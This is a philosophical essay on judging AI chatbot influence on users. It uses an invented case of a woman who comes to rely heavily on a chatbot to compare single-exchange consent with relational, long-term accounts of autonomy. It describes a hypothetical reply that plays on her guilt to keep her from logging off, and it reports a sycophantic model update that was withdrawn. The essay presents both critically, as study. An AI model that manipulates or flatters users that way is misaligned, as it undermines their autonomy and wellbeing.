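# Individual and relational accounts of user autonomy in judging AI influence

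## What does it mean for an AI to respect a user's autonomy?

Autonomy is self-government. A person is autonomous when the motives, reasons and values she lives by are her own. Philosophers have argued about what that requires since at least Kant, and doctors and lawyers use the idea whenever they ask whether a patient or client really agreed to something. The same question now comes up about AI chatbots, which many people consult about private matters. A chatbot can change what a user thinks or does without deceiving or forcing her.

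In an invented case, a woman named Ruth has fallen out with her sister over their mother's care. In March she asks a chatbot whether to answer an angry message from her sister. The reply describes what good or harm an answer might do, reminds her that the chatbot has only her side of the story, and suggests that she wait a day. Ruth agrees and waits. The next week she asks another question about her sister and again agrees with the advice. By September she asks the chatbot about every personal decision, including whether to apply for a job in another city, what to write to a man she has been seeing, and whether to go to a party. She now seldom rings the two friends she used to ask about such things. None of the replies has misled her. She knows that she is talking to a machine, she is free to ignore the advice, and she thinks about it each time before agreeing.

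The exchanges look acceptable one at a time, but it is harder to say whether the six months as a whole are acceptable. We don't know from the story whether Ruth likes the arrangement, whether she could stop, or whether the friends drifted away for reasons of their own. People who disagree about autonomy disagree partly about whether those questions matter at all.

### The basic terms

*Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) distinguishes freedom, the ability to act on one's desires, from autonomy, which depends on whether those desires are one's own. A man who becomes a dentist not because he likes the work but because his parents never let him imagine anything else may not be autonomous in that choice, even if nobody stops him from leaving. The entry also distinguishes basic autonomy, which most adults have and which protects them from being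 managed like children, from an ideal that perhaps nobody fully reaches. Concerns about a user's autonomy are usually about how far she is from the ideal, and need not imply that she has lost the standing to run her own affairs.

*Persuasion* means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether through good reasons or other means. A colleague who gets you to take an earlier train by showing you the timetable has persuaded you, and so has an advertiser who got you to buy soap with a jingle. When philosophers contrast persuasion with something worse, they generally mean *rational* persuasion, the kind the colleague used.

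*Manipulation* is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, as when a mother makes her grown son feel guilty so that he will come home for Christmas. Theorists disagree about exactly what counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes an influential view, from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, that manipulation is hidden influence. This definition suits the case of a con man, but it fits the mother poorly because her son knows exactly what she is doing. Other theorists define manipulation as trickery, which leaves the target with a false belief or an unwarranted emotion, or as pressure that falls short of force. Several definitions also require the manipulator to act intentionally, and it is unclear how their defenders should classify the same influence from software that nobody designed to exert it.

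Coercion is simpler, at least in the central cases. Kiener's *Coercion* defines it as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions, with the robber's "Your money or your life" as the standard example. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if she refuses, while an offer is a proposal to make her better off if she accepts. Ruth's story doesn't seem to include a threat.

*Reliance* is using an AI for a task, a decision or support. For example, a manager might sensibly rely on a chatbot to check the tone of his emails. Reliance can also be emotional. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a paper on AI companions (chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support), accepts that attachment to an AI can be meaningful without harming well-being or autonomy. The paper uses "overreliance" only for reliance that becomes more intense, compulsive, exclusive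 or autonomy-reducing.

*Dependence* is reliance that a person finds hard to reduce or can no longer function well without. The manager is dependent if he used to write his own emails and now cannot send one unchecked. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026), on a questionnaire that measures these habits, distinguishes this task-related dependence from a relational form, in which the user comes to put the AI ahead of other people and feels less need to talk to them.

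How much someone uses a chatbot is a poor guide to whether she depends on it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real conversations with AI can disempower users, tells raters in its guidelines not to treat heavy use as dependence. The guidelines contrast two people who might have equally long chat histories. One consults the AI regularly but also sees a therapist, talks to friends and copes when the AI is unavailable, while the other has only the AI. Ruth falls somewhere between them, but the story leaves unclear where.

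### Two standards

The single-exchange standard is one way to judge the chatbot's influence on Ruth. It considers each conversation separately and tests whether her agreement in it was informed and voluntary. Under this standard, how she spent her evenings in June doesn't affect whether her September conversation about the job passes.

The pattern standard applies instead to Ruth's relationships, her reliance on the chatbot and the alternatives still open to her, over weeks, months or years. Under this standard, a single reply matters mainly as part of that longer pattern.

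On the facts given, nothing is wrong under the single-exchange standard if informed consent requires only understanding and freedom from deception and pressure. Under the pattern standard, the drop in calls to friends is relevant and worth looking into, but whether it counts against the chatbot depends on facts missing from the story.

The standards can also differ in the opposite direction. Suppose Ruth's friendships had flourished all year, but on one night in May the chatbot had played on her guilt to keep her from logging off. Someone who looked only at the year as a whole might well miss this, though it would be clear to anyone who read that conversation.

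### How long a span, and what autonomy depends on

People arguing about these standards tend to conflate two questions: how long a period of a person's life is being judged, and what autonomy depends on, however long that period is.

Philosophers distinguish local autonomy, which concerns one choice or desire at one time, from global autonomy, which concerns a person's control over the direction of her life. A person can have one without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on autonomy mentions addicted smokers, who govern their lives in general but, on some views, cannot govern this one habit. The encyclopedia's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* summarises Diana Meyers's account of the reverse case. A girl raised to value marriage over a career may become very good at deciding particular matters for herself, yet never see whole ways of living as possible. Meyers would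 say that she has "episodic" autonomy but lacks "programmatic" autonomy, the capacity to decide the major questions of a life.

An individual account holds that autonomy depends on the person's own capacities and reflection, whatever their relationships. A relational account holds that social relationships either shape autonomy or are part of what it is. This distinction does not match the one between theories that look at single choices and theories that look at whole lives.

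Harry Frankfurt's individual account of autonomy can be used to judge a single choice. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, the modern discussion of personal autonomy begins with his work and Gerald Dworkin's in the 1970s. Frankfurt thought people have desires about their desires. Ruth wants to turn down the job, and she may also want that desire to be the one that moves her. On this account, the choice is hers if she endorses the desire without reservation and feels no reason to keep deliberating, regardless of where the desire came from.

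Many critics think it clearly matters how a person came to have a desire. A hypnotist could implant both the wish to refuse the job and the wholehearted endorsement of that wish, and Ruth would then satisfy Frankfurt's test while someone else ran her life. John Christman responded by adding a historical condition. In his later version, a desire is authentically a person's own if she would not be alienated from it were she to reflect critically on how it came about, where being alienated means judging the desire badly or feeling repelled by it. Whether Ruth's new habit of asking the chatbot first is her own therefore depends on how she would react to the full story of how she acquired it. The verdict still concerns one desire, but the evidence covers six months, so no single transcript could supply it. Ruth is also still the judge, and her friends matter only as part of the history she would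 reflect on.

Susan Brison's account, by contrast, is relational and can judge a single moment. On her view, however well a person reasons, her choice is autonomous only if she has a wide enough range of significant options when she makes it. Ruth could think equally carefully about two similar decisions, one in March and one in September, and on this view only the first might be autonomous, because by September there was nobody else she could realistically have asked.

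Marina Oshana's account is also relational, but it concerns a person's life as a whole. She treats autonomy as a lasting condition in which a person has "de facto power and authority" over the choices that matter to the direction of her life. Oshana argues that external conditions such as slavery are incompatible with autonomy, even if the person is content. Ruth's situation is nothing like slavery, and she can close the app whenever she likes, but on Oshana's account her contentment would not be enough to show that she is autonomous.

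The table puts one question from each theorist to Ruth's case.

| | Autonomy depends on the person's own capacities and reflection | Autonomy depends also on relationships and options |
|---|---|---|
| **One choice** | Frankfurt: does Ruth stand wholeheartedly behind her wish to turn down the job? | Brison: when she turned it down, did she have enough significant options open to her? |
| **Months, years or a life** | Christman: if she saw how her habit of asking the chatbot first had grown, would she accept the habit or recoil from it? | Oshana: does she still have the power, in fact, to decide where her life goes? |

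The single-exchange standard combines a short span with a roughly individual account of autonomy. The account is only roughly individual because a threat makes consent involuntary by taking options away. The pattern standard combines a long span with a relational account. Their defenders therefore disagree about both the span and the account, and an argument that settles one disagreement may leave the other unresolved. Someone who thinks autonomy is entirely a matter of Ruth's own reflection could still have good reason to read all six months of conversations, since Christman's test needs them. Others could count options as part of autonomy and still examine only one evening.

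### Why the choice matters for AI

People have always taken advice, and some have always relied too much on one adviser. Three features of current chatbots make it more urgent to decide how long a period of a user's conversations to examine when judging a chatbot's influence.

Chatbots can carry information from one conversation to the next. *From Reliance to Overreliance* describes how current systems hold long, open-ended conversations and adapt to the user's history with them. The advice Ruth gets in September may reflect what she disclosed in April, including which sort of answer she liked. An evaluator who reads only the September exchange won't see that history. The paper warns that tests of single responses may miss risks that build up over exchanges that are each harmless on their own. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a similar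 range of consequences, from immediate errors to gradual shifts in autonomy, skill and well-being. Unlike an immediate error, a gradual shift usually can't be seen in a single transcript.

Chatbots are also always available. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, compare them with the oracle at Delphi, which people travelled great distances to consult and whose answers they then had to interpret. A chatbot gives a specific answer to one typed sentence, and it is easier to reach than a friend. The researchers sorted users' questions by how much of the judgement the user handed over. Someone who asks for a good place to start is using the AI as a strategist, while someone who asks it to choose for her is using it as a decision-maker. Across about 68,000 prompts from two public collections, questions that handed over judgement became more common between 2023 and 2026. The researchers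 also analysed about 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people, who tended to underestimate how often they asked such questions and were often surprised and unhappy when they saw the count. The donor group was small, and the researchers state that they did not directly measure any loss of autonomy. Still, if people do not notice the habit forming, their consent to each exchange can hardly be taken as consent to the habit.

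When training these systems, developers also use ratings from users, often a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply, as one signal of which behaviour to reinforce. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT‑4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it had become too flattering and agreeable. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up falls short of informed consent because it records only that the user liked the reply at the time, and she may most like the reply that leaves her least to do. Cheng and colleagues cite an earlier large-scale analysis in which disempowering exchanges, such as those where the AI wrote a user's value-laden personal messages word for word, could receive higher approval than others. OpenAI promised to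 give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead, but a user can be satisfied for years with an arrangement that Oshana would call a loss of autonomy.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, found no consensus definition of autonomy for people's interactions with AI, and little research that follows users over long periods.

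## When is informed consent in a single exchange enough?

The phrase *informed consent* comes from medicine, where it describes what a patient gives before an operation. In their influential *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Faden and Beauchamp begin the chapter *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* with five elements that most writers on the subject already accepted: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence, and the consent itself. They thought this list reflected the worries of hospitals and malpractice courts more than the meaning of the phrase. On their own definition, a patient gives informed consent when she intentionally authorises a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and without substantial control by others.

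Faden and Beauchamp would have hesitated to apply any of this to Ruth. They accepted that "informed consent" could cover any largely autonomous authorisation, but kept the term for medicine and research because that is how people had used it. The single-exchange standard relies on the broader meaning, and some conditions of informed consent apply better than others in that broader sense.

### The conditions applied to one piece of advice

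Suppose that in the September conversation about the job in another city, the chatbot advises Ruth against applying because she has told it that the pay rise is small, her mother needs her nearby, and her last move made her miserable. She thinks about it and doesn't apply.

*Competence* is the ability to perform a particular task. Faden and Beauchamp insist on the word "particular": someone in an acute manic phase may be unable to decide about treatment but able to do so a month later. Hospital staff use competence to decide whose consent to ask for. Ruth can weigh up a job, so she is competent in this sense. But a chatbot usually answers whoever is typing, and nobody would have checked her competence if she had asked while drunk at three in the morning.

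Faden and Beauchamp hold that informed consent doesn't strictly require disclosure. A surgeon who needs an operation may already know all she needs to. Disclosure matters in practice because most people depend on whoever is seeking their consent for the relevant facts. Marchegiani (2024), writing about chatbots that pass as human, uses two tests to decide which facts are relevant. Under the intentions test, a false belief undermines autonomy if it leads a person to do something other than what she means to do, as when someone who wants to go to Oxford boards the train to Cambridge. Under the materiality test, which comes from medical law, the relevant facts are those that a reasonable person in her position would consider when deciding. Marchegiani argues that mistaking a chatbot for a human undermines autonomy under both tests.

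Ruth knows she is talking to a machine, but she may not know that the advice draws on what she typed in April, or that the developer trained the system partly on users' approval. A reasonable person might want to know these facts. Whether they are material to a decision about a job is arguable, and probably depends on how much they changed the reply.

*Understanding* has to be substantial but need not be complete. Ruth should understand that the chatbot is relying only on her description of her mother's condition and can't check it. In *Respect for Autonomy*, a chapter of their medical ethics textbook, Beauchamp and Childress discuss a patient who signs a consent form without reading it. She may be autonomously trusting the doctor, but she hasn't autonomously authorised the procedure, because she lacks important information about it. If Ruth skips the reasons and reads only the last line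 of the reply, she is in much the same position.

A choice is *voluntary* when nobody else controls it. Much influence falls short of control, and nobody threatened Ruth. Manipulation is the difficult case, and theories of it are discussed separately below.

*Authorisation* fits advice least well. Faden and Beauchamp distinguish it from assent, which can be mere submission. A child who bends over for the headmaster's cane has assented, but he hasn't given permission to be caned. To authorise an act is to give someone else the authority to carry it out while taking on some responsibility for it. When Ruth follows the chatbot's advice not to apply for a job, she is the one who doesn't apply, so there is no act by the chatbot for her to authorise. If she had asked it to send an email turning the job down, the condition would fit easily.

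Faden and Beauchamp allow that a patient might, in an unusual case, give genuine informed consent by authorising her doctor to make every decision about her treatment. By the same reasoning, Ruth could decide one evening to let the chatbot settle all her personal questions, and that one consent would cover the whole pattern. But nothing in her story suggests that she did. She agreed to many separate pieces of advice, and the habit grew out of them.

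Beauchamp (2017), in *The Idea of a “Standard View” of Informed Consent*, later listed seven elements, including the professional's recommendation and the patient's understanding of it. The chatbot gives Ruth only a recommendation. Whether her consent is enough therefore depends mostly on whether she understands the recommendation, whether she acts voluntarily, and whether the choice she makes afterwards is really hers.

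### What makes the choice hers

Frankfurt's answer was wholehearted endorsement, which he illustrated with three drug addicts. According to the political theorist Christian Rostbøll, the unwilling addict takes the drug but wants to act on a different desire, so he can describe his craving as "a force other than his own". A second addict, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. The willing addict wants to keep craving the drug, and if the craving faded, he would do what he could to get it back, according to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*.

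When Ruth opens the app to ask about the job, she could be like any of the three. She might wish she could work it out alone and feel annoyed with herself for asking. She might never have thought about the habit. Or she might like having a chatbot to ask, and would look for another if this one closed. On Frankfurt's account, she fully stands behind what she is doing only in the last case. She would do so even if she couldn't stop, so she can be dependent and still pass his test.

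Beauchamp and Childress object that a strong desire can produce its own endorsement. An alcoholic's craving may lead him to approve of drinking, and his approval then shows only how strong the craving is. Similarly, if Ruth has come to dislike deciding alone, she may approve of the chatbot because it spares her from doing so. They also think the test is too demanding. People choose snacks in a supermarket without ever reflecting on their desire for them, and few would deny that those choices are their own.

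Gerald Dworkin defined autonomy, in a passage that Beauchamp and Childress quote, as the capacity to "reflect critically upon" one's preferences and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order values. He also required what he called procedural independence, which means that manipulation and similar influences must not have subverted that reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with substantive independence, which also requires that other people not constrain a person when she forms her desires and plans. A woman who enters a strict convent after long, unmanipulated thought has procedural independence, even though she will mostly follow the abbess's orders afterwards.

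On Dworkin's account, Ruth may follow the chatbot's advice every time and still be autonomous, as long as nothing has subverted her thinking about whether to follow it. Nothing had done so in March. Whether she was still autonomous in September depends on whether the replies in between count as subverting influences, and nobody can decide that without a theory of manipulation.

Christman looked at how the desire arose. Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993) quotes the three conditions Christman proposed in 1991. The first is that the person did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. The second is that her lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection. The third is that her reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

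Christman's earlier test of autonomy asked about a person's attitude to the process that shaped her. In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, a reply to Mele, Christman (1993) admitted that a person can object to the process and still be glad of the result. He might love being able to play the piano, for example, but hate the methods of the crotchety teacher who taught him. The later version of his test, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, therefore asks about the person's attitude to the result instead. He imagines a revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted to the cause only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If she would now disavow the devotion, she was not autonomous in acting on it.

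Christman's test is easier to pass than Frankfurt's in one way, since it allows mixed feelings. A person is alienated from a trait only if she wants to reject it and resist its effects, so putting up with it ironically doesn't count as alienation. But Christman also requires that an autonomous person be able to alter the traits she would repudiate, not just see them clearly, and Frankfurt's willing addict may lack that ability.

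Suppose Ruth reads through all six months of her conversations. If she winces at how quickly she stopped arguing but is still glad of her habit of relying on the chatbot, the habit is her own. If she is appalled and wants to be rid of it, she was not autonomous in relying on the chatbot, even if every separate consent was informed. Christman intends people to reflect on one trait at a time, so the habit could fail his test for autonomy while her decision about the job passes it. She might decide that staying near her mother was right, whatever led her to it.

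### Three tests for manipulation

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines the validity of consent. But Cohen (2025) writes in *An Elusive Concept* that philosophers still lack a broad theory of what manipulation means or of its moral status. Three proposals can be tested on the night in May when the chatbot played on Ruth's guilt. Suppose she typed goodnight, and it replied that it had hoped she would stay and that people always seem to leave when things get difficult.

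Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum count influence as manipulation only if it is intentional, hidden and exploits a weakness in the person's decision-making. Ruth's guilt is such a weakness. But she can read the appeal to it on the screen, and no employee wrote that sentence or meant her to see it. A defender of the theory could reply that the company hid its motive, if it trained the chatbot to prolong conversations because longer ones earn more. That reply would work for some companies. But if the chatbot merely picked up the line from the way people talk, it is hard to identify anyone who was hiding anything.

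Michael Klenk doesn't think manipulation has to be hidden. On his theory, manipulation is careless influence, in which the manipulator wants a certain effect and chooses the means without caring whether they show the person good reasons. The line about people leaving fits this well, since there was no attempt to show Ruth a reason for staying up. The theory also suits AI because it doesn't require a deliberate plan to manipulate. But it may count too much as manipulation. If training favoured whatever users approved of, the September reply contains sound reasons because users happen to like them, and a strict reading of Klenk's theory might count that reply as careless too. A developer who separately checked that the advice was sound could answer this charge better than one who only counted thumbs-up ratings.

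El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define rational persuasion and manipulation by features of the output, which avoids the question of whose intention or carelessness is at issue. Both categories cover outputs likely to shape, reinforce or change what a user believes, prefers or does. An output is rationally persuasive if it does this by giving relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it does this by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the user's decision-making or "cognitive autonomy". By this test, the May reply is manipulative if it was likely to interfere with Ruth's decision to go to bed, even if nobody intended it.

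The September reply is harder to classify. It gave relevant reasons, but if it also dwelt on what Ruth would lose by moving, it may have worked partly because people tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice", and give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise while shaming a client about his body. They also treat a sound argument in language the listener can't understand as manipulation in disguise, so whether an argument counts as rational persuasion depends on who receives it.

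Dworkin defines autonomous reflection partly by the absence of manipulation, and El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation partly by damage to autonomy. Using both definitions also risks circularity, so anyone who does needs a separate account of what counts as damage to autonomy. The list of known biases helps but isn't enough, because a reply can draw on a bias without impairing the reader's thinking.

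The output test is the easiest of the three for an evaluator to apply to a transcript. Klenk's test seems to me closest to what was wrong with the May reply, but it requires evidence about how the developer chose and checked the system's behaviour, which a transcript doesn't contain.

### The case for judging one exchange at a time

The standard's main advantage is that an evaluator can apply it by reading what the chatbot wrote. El-Sayed and colleagues give a similar reason for focusing on the process of persuasion rather than its outcomes, which have more confounding causes. The same advice to count calories may help one person and harm another who is already underweight. Ruth's friends may have drifted away because one had a baby and the other moved, but an evaluator can see that the May reply played on her guilt without knowing why they drifted away.

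This advantage is limited, because a transcript shows what the chatbot disclosed and how Ruth agreed, but not whether she understood. Faden and Beauchamp distinguish informed consent as an autonomous authorisation from informed consent as whatever satisfies an institution's rules, and show that each can occur without the other. In their example, nineteen-year-old Carol decides after careful discussion to give her injured twin a kidney, in a state where the age of consent to surgery is twenty-one. Her decision is autonomous but legally ineffective. Conversely, they describe a North Carolina statute under which a signed form counted as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the actual patient had not.

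An evaluator who checks a transcript for disclosure and agreement is measuring something like the North Carolina kind of consent. Faden and Beauchamp suggest judging sets of consent rules by comparison. Other things being equal, one set is better than another if it produces more autonomous authorisations, rejects fewer of them, and accepts fewer agreements that only look autonomous. A test of single exchanges could do well by that measure for many ordinary requests.

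Responsibility is also easier to assign for a definite act. If the chatbot misstates the salary on 9 September, the provider can be asked to answer for that false sentence. It is much less clear who caused six months of increasing reliance, since Ruth contributed to it every time she opened the app. Faden and Beauchamp explain the law's preference for disclosure rules similarly, saying that courts need a workable and fair method of assessing injury and responsibility. When Ruth makes an informed decision not to apply, at least part of the responsibility for it is hers.

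The most persuasive reason is that the standard leaves people free to make odd or unpopular choices. Beauchamp and Childress consider a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion. If his religious upbringing made the refusal non-autonomous, they argue, many choices the rest of us make because we trust institutions would be just as unworthy of respect. They also hold that a right to choose doesn't imply a duty to choose. They cite a study of 800 people aged 65 or over in which 28% of Korean Americans and 41% of Mexican Americans thought the patient should make decisions about life support, compared with 60% of African Americans and 65% of European Americans. Many of the others preferred to leave the decisions to the family. An evaluator who treated deference as a sign of impaired autonomy would misjudge many people who simply want someone else to decide.

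Ruth may be one of them. Perhaps her friends gave bad advice and enjoyed the drama. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the general worry that if a theory denies that people are autonomous when they freely choose to live under someone else's direction, it reserves autonomy for ways of life its proponents find acceptable.

### When earlier exchanges have shaped her judgement

The serious difficulty is that the exchanges since March have partly shaped the Ruth who consents in September. Suppose that over the summer the chatbot often reminded her, reasonably enough each time, that she could spare herself stress by leaving things as they were. By September she sees "it would be stressful" as a decisive reason not to apply for a job, whereas in March she would have seen it as one reason among several. She understands the September reply, nobody is pressing her, and she means to follow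 it. Her consent meets every condition because the conditions concern only that conversation, and the weight she gives to stress comes from earlier ones.

El-Sayed and colleagues warn that persuasion can happen in small, sometimes unnoticeable steps over long interactions. Ruth's case needn't involve manipulation, since every reminder about stress may have been fair. Frankfurt's account doesn't help here, because he doesn't think the origin of a desire matters. Dworkin's account helps only if the reminders subverted her reflection, and it is hard to identify one that did.

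Christman's defenders have a better reply, which is that his test takes the history into account without requiring anyone to find a manipulative sentence. If Ruth would recoil from her new dread of stress on seeing how it grew, then it isn't authentically hers, and her consent in September doesn't show that it is. An outsider doesn't have to decide how she ought to live, either. Christman calls the test "purely subjective" because it is applied from her own point of view and doesn't require her to know herself accurately.

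This reply succeeds for a user who would recoil. Anyone who accepts it can keep the individual account of autonomy, but must drop the claim that one conversation is enough to judge AI influence.

It works less well for a user who would not recoil. If Ruth now cares a great deal about avoiding stress, she will read the old conversations with that in mind and probably think the chatbot did her a favour. Christman anticipated part of this problem by ruling out reflection under distorting factors that guarantee a particular result, such as drugs that prevent concentration, torture, or an education that severely limits a person's chances to raise questions. But months of advice that Ruth was free to ignore don't look like any of these.

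Christman could widen the exclusion to cover gentler influences, but then it would be hard to know where to stop. Parents, teachers and friends all shape the standards by which people later judge their upbringing. Christman himself reviews evidence that self-misunderstanding is normal: people credit themselves with their successes, blame circumstances for their failures, and find flaws in evidence that makes them look bad. Ruth passes his test if the exclusion stays narrow, but an exclusion wide enough to catch her may catch nearly everyone.

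The test is also hard to carry out. Christman conceded in 1993 that hypothetical conditions are "notoriously problematic", because irrelevant accidents could affect how the imagined reflection turns out. Ruth might be horrified if her sister read the conversations aloud to her, but shrug if the chatbot summarised them. An evaluator could try a rough version of the test by showing real users their own histories. The people who donated their prompts to Cheng and colleagues were often surprised and unhappy at how frequently they had handed over a judgement, which suggests that some users would react similarly. But being unhappy about how often they did this is much weaker than alienation in Christman's sense, which means wanting to reject the habit.

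The single-exchange standard is therefore reasonable for a limited set of cases. When Ruth first asked about her sister in March, she had no history with the chatbot, and her informed, voluntary agreement settled the matter about as well as such agreement does between people. The same is true of the many requests unrelated to earlier ones. By September, her agreement is still evidence that the choice is hers, but weaker evidence, because the chatbot has influenced how she weighs reasons of this kind.

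Christman's test then identifies the users who would object if they saw what had happened. An individual theorist can accept that contented users pass. If Ruth knows how she came to live this way and still wants to, the choice is hers. Relational theorists often reply that contentment can be part of what has gone wrong. The example they argue over is the Deferential Wife, who is happy to put her husband's wishes before her own.

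## What do relational accounts of autonomy require?

Thomas Hill introduced the example of the Deferential Wife in a 1973 article on servility. She buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants, and moves to a new city for his career, giving little weight to the friends she leaves behind. He doesn't defer to her on other matters in return. She has few interests and ideals of her own, and she ranks them below his. She is happy and takes pride in serving him well.

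Garnett points out in *Ghost-Written Lives* that the example has to assume, somewhat artificially, that the husband doesn't threaten his wife, that a divorce wouldn't ruin her, and that she has other reasonable ways to live. Most real women in unequal relationships probably defer because the alternatives are worse. Their problem is with those alternatives rather than their own values, just as a mugging victim's problem is with the mugger. The wife in Hill's example would defer even if she had every other option, because she believes that a wife should.

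Many people feel that she is not governing her own life. Philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to explain why, and relational theories of autonomy are partly attempts to do so.

### Why procedural theories find her autonomous

Procedural theories such as Frankfurt's and Christman's judge only how a person formed or endorsed a preference, regardless of what the preference is for. The Deferential Wife wholeheartedly endorses her deference, which is enough for autonomy on Frankfurt's theory. She would probably also approve of the upbringing that taught her to defer if she looked back at it, so she wouldn't be alienated in Christman's sense.

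Garnett thinks that no theory of this type could reliably exclude the wife, and calls this "the problem of the plastic self". Most modern philosophers identify the self with some arrangement of a person's actual desires, values and beliefs, rather than with a true self that exists apart from them. But people vary so much that almost any value can be central to that arrangement, as deference is for the wife.

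The alternative is a substantive theory, which also builds in values such as self-respect or non-subservience. On a strong version, a preference for subservience can't be autonomous, however the person came by it. Hill thought that the wife failed to respect herself as her husband's moral equal. Garnett objects that substantive theories risk describing something other than autonomy. People can govern themselves badly, so even if the wife is wrong about what she owes her husband, defenders of these theories still have to explain why her mistake is also a failure of self-government. Weak substantive theories avoid some of this difficulty because they place no limits on what she may prefer and require only that she have a certain attitude to herself, such as self-respect.

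*Adaptive preferences*, which people form by adjusting to the options they have, raise a similar problem. In Jon Elster's version of the fable, a fox finds he can't reach some grapes and decides he doesn't want them. Elster thought this happens unconsciously, to spare the fox the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. If the fox had tasted the grapes and found them sour, his preference would have changed through learning instead. Martha Nussbaum's example is Vasanti, a poor woman in India whose husband abused her. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of what women have to put up with. Her expectations came from a lifetime of habit, not from talking herself out of a particular desire.

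Ruth could be like the fox. Suppose her two friends took days to answer her messages in the spring, and she now says she never got much out of talking to them. She may have learned that their advice was poor. But if their silence hurt, and she stopped wanting their company so that it would stop hurting, her preference is adaptive. She would tell an evaluator the same thing in either case.

On Frankfurt's account, the fox's indifference to grapes is his own as long as it is wholehearted. The fox might fail Christman's test, because he could be embarrassed to learn how he lost interest. Vasanti is less likely to fail it if she looks back on her upbringing and sees only how women find out what life is like.

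Some theorists don't want a theory of autonomy to classify Vasanti as non-autonomous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Serene Khader bases her notion of adaptive preferences on a modest idea of what is good for people, and holds that someone can have such preferences and still be autonomous. This approach allows one to say that Vasanti deserves much better without saying that she can't think for herself. Natalie Stoljar takes a middle position in a chapter of *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (Veltman and Piper, 2014). She argues that adapting to circumstances doesn't in itself undermine autonomy, but that many of the cases feminists worry about fail the tests of both procedural and substantive theories.

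### Two ways in which relationships can matter

All relational theorists think that relationships affect autonomy, but they disagree about how. On a *causal* account, relationships help or hinder the development of the capacity for autonomy, as good or bad teaching affects whether a child learns to read. Once she has learned, she can read without a teacher. On a *constitutive* account, some relationships or social conditions are part of what autonomy is, as having a spouse is part of being married, so a person can't be autonomous without them, however good her upbringing.

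The difference between causal and constitutive accounts matters most when someone thinks well but lives in terrible circumstances. A causal theorist can call her fully autonomous, but a constitutive theorist might disagree. If Ruth thinks as clearly in September as she did in March, a causal theorist would not say that losing touch with her friends has made her less autonomous. A constitutive theorist might say that the loss itself has, depending on which relationships or conditions the theory requires.

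### Reflection and skill

Marilyn Friedman's theory is procedural and causal. She holds that a person acts autonomously when she acts on wants that she has reflected on and endorsed and that express what she cares about deeply. This reflection needn't be deliberate or even conscious, and it can include feelings. For example, a wife who feels slightly annoyed whenever her husband answers for her may already have begun to reflect in this way.

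Friedman applies this to a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of her religious beliefs about marriage. The danger makes it less likely that her choice reflects what she really cares about, but it still may. If it does, Friedman would call the choice autonomous, even if the woman knows she will lose some autonomy later by staying and puts her faith first. Friedman still thinks this woman is less autonomous than someone who rejects norms that devalue autonomy. By the same reasoning, the Deferential Wife is autonomous, though not to the highest degree, as long as deference is among the things she cares about most.

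Critics reply that reflection doesn't help much when someone has absorbed a norm deeply enough. Paul Benson describes an eighteen-year-old student with good marks and plenty of friends who regularly feels bad because she doesn't have "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and body. She believes so deeply that her worth depends on her appearance that reflecting on this belief only confirms it.

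Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, defends the procedural approach by applying its tests over time. She would examine whether a person was competent and reflective when she began to defer and whether she still is, not just at the moment of choice. Someone can hand over her decisions and remain autonomous if she is competent and reflective enough either when she begins or while she continues to defer. This helps explain the case of Ruth, who was deciding things for herself as recently as March. It probably helps less with the student, because she may have learned what girls should look like before she was old enough to reflect on it.

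Diana Meyers thinks of autonomy as a set of skills that people use to discover what they are like, decide what they want to be like, and live accordingly. She argues that women in Western cultures learn to be emotionally perceptive, which helps with discovery, but get less encouragement to define and direct themselves. Men tend to have the opposite problem. On this view, the Deferential Wife might be perceptive and good at everyday decisions but have had little practice deciding what her life should be about.

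Meyers is reluctant to conclude that such women never choose autonomously. Writing about female genital cutting, she notes that some women decide that tradition, or marriage and children, matters more to them than bodily integrity. She favours education that exercises women's imagination and self-understanding. In one programme she discusses, women imagined the lives of women who shared their religion but lived in other cultures.

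Meyers acknowledges a weakness in her theory. If any way of life can be autonomous, a theorist may overlook a person who functions smoothly but needs a "drastic overhaul". Meyers also holds that people need self-respect to exercise the skills of autonomy, and some critics take this as a sign that her theory isn't neutral about values.

This theory is easy to apply to Ruth because skills can fade. If she hasn't made a personal decision without help since June, she may be as out of practice as the manager who can no longer send an email without having it checked.

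### Trusting one's own judgement

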